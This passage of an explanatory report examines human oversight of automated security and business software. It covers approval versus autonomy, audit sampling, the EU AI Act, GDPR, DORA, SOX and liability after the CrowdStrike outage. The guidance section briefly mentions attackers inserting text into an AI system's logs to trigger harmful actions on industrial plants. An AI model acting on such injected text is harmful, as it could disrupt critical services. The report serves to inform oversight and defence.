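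*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a way to test whether reviewers actually check what they approve. Managers measure how long reviewers take and how often they change or reject proposals. They also plant wrong proposals that look ordinary, and block them from taking effect. If reviewers approve the planted mistakes, the system is in practice more autonomous than its policy states. A company could run this test on containment requests within a few weeks.

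### The dispute over approving each action

Critics of requiring a person to approve each action argue that it is too slow. Curt Aubley, chief executive of the security company Sevii, says in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) that software should detect and repair at machine speed without waiting for a person at every step, while people set policy and protect critical systems. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) adds that defenders now face attacks that advance as fast as a language model can write. Intruders who reach a second machine within half an hour already leave little time for review.

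A second objection is that approval becomes a formality. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* calls a disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an "operational liability". The evidence from coding agents supports this objection where requests are frequent, and the Microsoft trial offers some evidence that it also applies to security staff.

Supporters of human approval reply that software often lacks important facts. Durbin (2026) argues in *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* that few organisations can guarantee the quality of the data their systems use, and that removing people creates "a single point of systemic failure". Durbin, who writes for the Information Security Forum, wants a human in the loop by default for any AI that can act on live systems. Dotterrer and colleagues, despite their concern about speed, acknowledge that defence agents trained by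 reinforcement learning struggle with context and unfamiliar networks.

Business context is a good reason to require human approval only if the reviewer has that context. An analyst who reads the same logs as the software may have no more information about a planned migration than the software has. The analyst's advantage is being able to phone the server's owner and ask, which matters most when the answer is not in any record the software can check.

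Accountability is a stronger reason to have a person decide on the actions that could do the most harm. If isolating a server could stop a hospital from admitting patients, someone with the authority to accept that risk should decide whether to take it. An analyst asked to approve the action seldom has that authority, but the hospital's managers do, and they can decide in advance which servers the software may isolate and under what conditions.

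The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. Aubley would still have people approve the isolation, restarting or patching of high-value systems, and Durbin accepts that automatic containment can save an organisation in the first seconds of an attack. They disagree mainly about the default for cases in between, such as suspending an ordinary employee's account. Under the formula, acting first is better if someone can restore the account quickly, and asking first is better if the employee might be locked out for a whole weekend.

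### Setting limits and checking samples

In a middle position, people set the limits within which software acts and check a sample of what it did. Slankamenac wants an organisation's leaders to decide which processes must not be interrupted and in which ones an agent may act immediately. Security specialists would then build those decisions into permissions and workflows. Computer Weekly recommends giving the software narrow powers at first and widening them as people gain confidence in it.

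If reviewers examine 300 automatic isolations and find none wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A company that isolates two machines a day would need 150 days to reach 300. This fits the advice of Aaron Bugal of Sophos, who told PCQuest that reviewing past decisions matters most in the first 90 to 180 days.

A company cannot use the same method to justify automatic action on systems where it rarely intervenes. If it isolates a production server three times a year, it would need a century to collect 300 cases. It has to keep asking a person for approval first, or rely on exercises. Durbin recommends exercises in which the tools are wrong, slow or compromised, so that staff practise questioning them and recovering from their mistakes.

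Missed attacks are also hard to find by sampling. If software dismisses 1,000 alerts a day and one of them is a real attack, a random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. Reviewers should sample more heavily where a miss would do the most damage, or where the software's confidence score was lowest.

The Microsoft trial also suggests hiding the software's verdict until the reviewer has reached their own. When the software wrongly judged attacks "harmless", analysts who did not see its verdict caught 83% of them, compared with 54% for analysts who did. Auditing some alerts from scratch also gives analysts the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended, which helps them keep the skills they will need when the software fails.

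## Law, standards and responsibility

Organisations mostly decide for themselves how closely people supervise this software. The law limits that choice in places, but as of December 2026 it restricts office bots that make decisions about people much more than it restricts security software that cuts people off from their computers.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer than most laws to requiring the kind of oversight described so far. It requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system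 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. But somebody must be able to step in, so a system that acts overnight with nobody on shift would be unlikely to comply.

The duty does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

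Most security software will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. Playbooks and ordinary RPA bots follow rules written entirely by people, and the Act's preamble excludes such systems from its definition of AI. Statistical detectors and language-model agents count as AI, but Article 14 applies to them only if they fall into a high-risk category. The nearest category in Annex III covers "safety components" in critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

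Recital 55 of the Act states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 take the same position, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. An AI system that monitors water pressure can therefore be high-risk, but a cybersecurity system that isolates the computer displaying the pressure is not, even though a wrong isolation could leave the plant's staff unable to see the reading.

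The law is less clear on security software built into a regulated product. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that the draft guidelines treat cybersecurity AI in Annex I products as potentially in scope. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports a similar reading for wireless devices. But the draft guidelines predate the July 2026 regulation, which narrowed the definition of a safety component. The component must now either be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or endanger them if it fails. An intrusion blocker in a home router would probably meet neither condition, but one in a wireless insulin pump might meet the second if its failure could stop the pump.

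Article 4 of the Act, which already applies to security teams, requires any organisation that uses AI in its work to help its staff understand it. The July regulation weakened this duty by removing the requirement that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may do more about outages. It covers software that removes or quarantines malware, and it requires manufacturers to limit the harm their products do to the availability of other devices and networks. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

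### Bots that decide about people

Annex III of the AI Act also covers employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). An exception applies to systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome. A tool that only puts job applications into a standard format could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would be much less likely to. A supplier that relies on the exception must document its reasons before selling the system.

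The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and its scope does not depend on whether the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. This covers a bot that refuses a loan using three fixed rules as much as a neural network that does the same.

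Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it off. The EU's data protection authorities advise that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A lender whose staff approve almost everything the software proposes therefore faces legal as well as practical problems.

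Article 22 of the GDPR seldom applies to invoice bots, because most of what they do affects companies rather than individuals. Blocking a person's account is more likely to fall under it. An office worker who loses access for an afternoon is probably not affected significantly enough, but someone whose income depends on the account may be. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

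These limits may be loosening. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the European Commission proposed rewording the EU version in November 2025.

### Company accounts and banks

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to a company's financial accounts even when bots make the entries, though it does not mention bots. Section 404 requires the management of a US-listed company to assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting works, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also examine that control. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's reports and their evaluation of its controls.

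If the invoice bot posts to such a company's ledger, managers need evidence of who can change the bot, what its account can do and how anyone would notice a wrong entry. The law lets them choose the controls, and many use COSO's general framework. Unregistered bots, like those at the Fortune 500 company, are a legal risk because executives cannot properly evaluate a control they do not know about.

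These rules mostly do not cover security software. In the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the software company SolarWinds, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a related law on internal accounting controls did not extend to cybersecurity controls in general.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets more specific duties for banks, insurers and many other financial firms. Article 9 requires them to design their networks so that connections can be cut instantly to stop an attack spreading, and it lists automated isolation as one of the methods they may use. Firms can therefore choose whether a person or a program triggers the disconnection.

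The same article requires a bank to record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems in a controlled way. This is hard to do when a security supplier sends new detection data ten times a day. No bank could examine every update by hand, so in practice banks have to rely on staged releases and delayed updates.

DORA leaves a bank fully responsible for its own compliance when it buys in a service. It also lets EU regulators oversee suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, but not CrowdStrike.

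### Action on somebody else's network

So far the software has acted on machines that its owner controls, or that the owner's supplier has permission to change. Even blocking an attacker's address fits, because the organisation's own machines refuse the traffic, but deleting files from the attacker's server does not.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access or damage another person's computer without authorisation, and it contains no exception for victims who strike back. This makes practical sense because attackers often work through hijacked machines, so an automatic counter-attack could easily hit a hospital or small business that had also been attacked. The speed of an automated response does not change the legal position, and a company should not give a defence agent the tools to act outside the company's own systems.

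Governments can authorise operations that companies cannot. The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires these weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so a cyber agent does not need the senior review that the directive requires for some autonomous weapons. Other military orders and the law of armed conflict can still apply to what the agent does.

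Dotterrer and colleagues, researchers at the US Army's Cyber Institute, argue that no organisation has specifically dealt with the new problems that autonomous AI raises in cyber operations. Their main example is the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage. These rules assume that a person makes those judgements. If software acts alone, it is unclear how anyone ensures compliance or who is responsible for a breach. The researchers do not conclude that a person must approve every action. They cite research suggesting that this is not always necessary, and add that software might avoid some errors people make under stress.

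They argue that escalation happens in a cycle. Operators have good reason to distrust agents that are weak and easily manipulated, so organisations delay using them. Without experience of these agents in use, governments write rules that are too strict or too loose, or write none. Meanwhile, attackers get the same technology and can use it with little infrastructure and no approval process. Their attacks then put defenders under pressure to deploy agents before solving the original problems, and the cycle starts again.

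"Escalation" here means the spread of offensive capability and the pressure it creates. The paper does not analyse automated defences retaliating against each other. For defence inside one's own network, the risk it describes is premature deployment. That risk is plausible, and the SOC practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed felt a similar pressure. But the cycle comes from three months of expert discussion, and the researchers did not measure any of its links.

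One proposal is to start with national rules, which could later become a basis for international agreement, and to use the EU's AI Act as one starting point. The Act is an odd model for this purpose because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and its category for critical infrastructure leaves out components used only for cybersecurity.

### What official guidance recommends

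Civilian agencies have published more practical advice, although little of it is binding. In April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced its guide to incident response with Special Publication 800-61, revision 3. The new guide, which is voluntary for private companies, follows NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, whose examples of containment include automatic action by security products and manual action chosen by staff.

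The 2012 version gave more guidance on when to isolate a machine. It advised weighing the possible damage, the need to keep services available and the need to preserve evidence. It also warned that some malware regularly contacts another machine and destroys data if the connection fails. Even correctly isolating a machine can therefore do harm, which is easy to overlook when comparing immediate action with waiting.

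Guidance for industrial control systems is more cautious, because a wrong command can injure people. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in such systems, that people should remain responsible for those decisions, and that plants should be designed to keep running safely if the AI fails. They also recommend that, where possible, the plant send data out to the AI system instead of letting the AI system connect in. Without that connection, an attacker who inserts text into the AI system's logs cannot use it to shut down a pump.

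Singapore's government published a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions before deployment and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking over time whether this oversight still works.

Voluntary guidance can gain some force indirectly. A customer can write it into a contract, and a court or an insurer may later ask why a company ignored advice that its government had published.

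### Who bears the loss after an outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is the best test so far of who pays when automated defence fails. A faulty update caused it, rather than a tool wrongly isolating a machine, but both kinds of failure lead to the same dispute among supplier, customer and insurer. Most of the lawsuits have ended, and no decision so far has made CrowdStrike pay.

| Who sued | Main argument | Result or latest known stage |
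|---|---|---|
| Airline passengers | CrowdStrike was negligent | Dismissed in June 2025; an appeal court agreed in May 2026 |
| Investors | CrowdStrike misled them | Dismissed in January 2026; final |
| Shareholders acting on CrowdStrike's behalf | Its directors and officers breached their duties | Remaining cases dismissed in March and April 2026 |
| Delta Air Lines | CrowdStrike was grossly negligent and changed Delta's computers without permission | Partly survived in May 2025; both sides still gathering evidence in mid-2026 |

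These dates come from CrowdStrike's accounts for the quarter to April 2026 and from *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts. Neither of the main dismissals decided whether the company had tested its update properly. According to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, the passengers lost because the US Airline Deregulation Act overrode their claims. The investors lost partly because they had not shown a plausible motive for fraud.

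Delta's case comes closest to addressing whether CrowdStrike took enough care. The outage caused the airline to cancel about 7,000 flights. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's argument that CrowdStrike released the update with hardly any testing and without staged deployment. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the slow recovery on Delta's outdated systems and say the airline refused their help. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

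A lawyer quoted by Security Management said that most security suppliers' contracts exclude or cap this kind of damages, so a customer could win in court and still recover less than it spent on the case. Courts in many US states will not enforce such a cap against gross negligence, but Delta may recover little if it proves only ordinary carelessness.

Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of computer trespass. CrowdStrike says its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. The court let the claim continue. If Delta wins on this claim, suppliers that change customers' machines automatically will need much clearer permission for each kind of change, including isolation.

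By the end of April 2026, CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in expenses from the outage after insurance, not including the packages it offered customers to keep their business. Delta alone has put its loss at about $500 million. Unless Delta wins a large award, customers will have borne most of the cost. Passengers who cannot recover their losses from CrowdStrike have also borne some of it.

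Insurance covers less of the gap than a customer might expect. In July 2026 Homesite, one of United Airlines' insurers, asked a federal court to rule that it owed nothing for United's outage losses. Romero (2026), in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, explains that United must bear the first $50 million of losses, called the retention, before the insurance pays. Homesite alleges that United counted money it had recovered from others towards the retention.

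Suppose an airline with a $50 million retention loses $80 million and recovers $30 million from its suppliers. If the recovery counts towards the retention, the insurers owe the $30 million above the retention and the airline bears $20 million. If the airline must first subtract the recovery from its loss, the remaining $50 million does not exceed the retention, so the insurers owe nothing and the airline bears the full $50 million.

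Homesite also disputes travel certificates that United gave passengers as "gestures of goodwill", and revenue claimed for later flights that ran on schedule. A ruling for Southwest Airlines over a different outage may help airlines in such disputes. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* reports that in January 2026 a judge broadly interpreted costs that Southwest would not have incurred "but for" the interruption. But policies are worded differently, so a company needs to check in advance whether its insurance covers a supplier's mistake as well as an attack.

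The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will protect consumers more than businesses. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim for injury or the loss of private data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover a company's lost revenue, which was the main damage in the CrowdStrike outage.

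If security software wrongly isolates a server, the customer may have an even weaker case than Delta's. Manuals warn that isolation may disrupt legitimate work, so the supplier can argue that the product worked as described and that the customer chose to let it act without approval. Warranties may not help either. CrowdStrike's accounts describe a limited warranty that pays some of the costs of a breach for customers of its managed service, but mention no equivalent for outages caused by its own software. A supplier that pays for missed attacks but not for wrongful isolations has a financial reason to make its software act more readily. Customers with enough bargaining power could ask for compensation for both.
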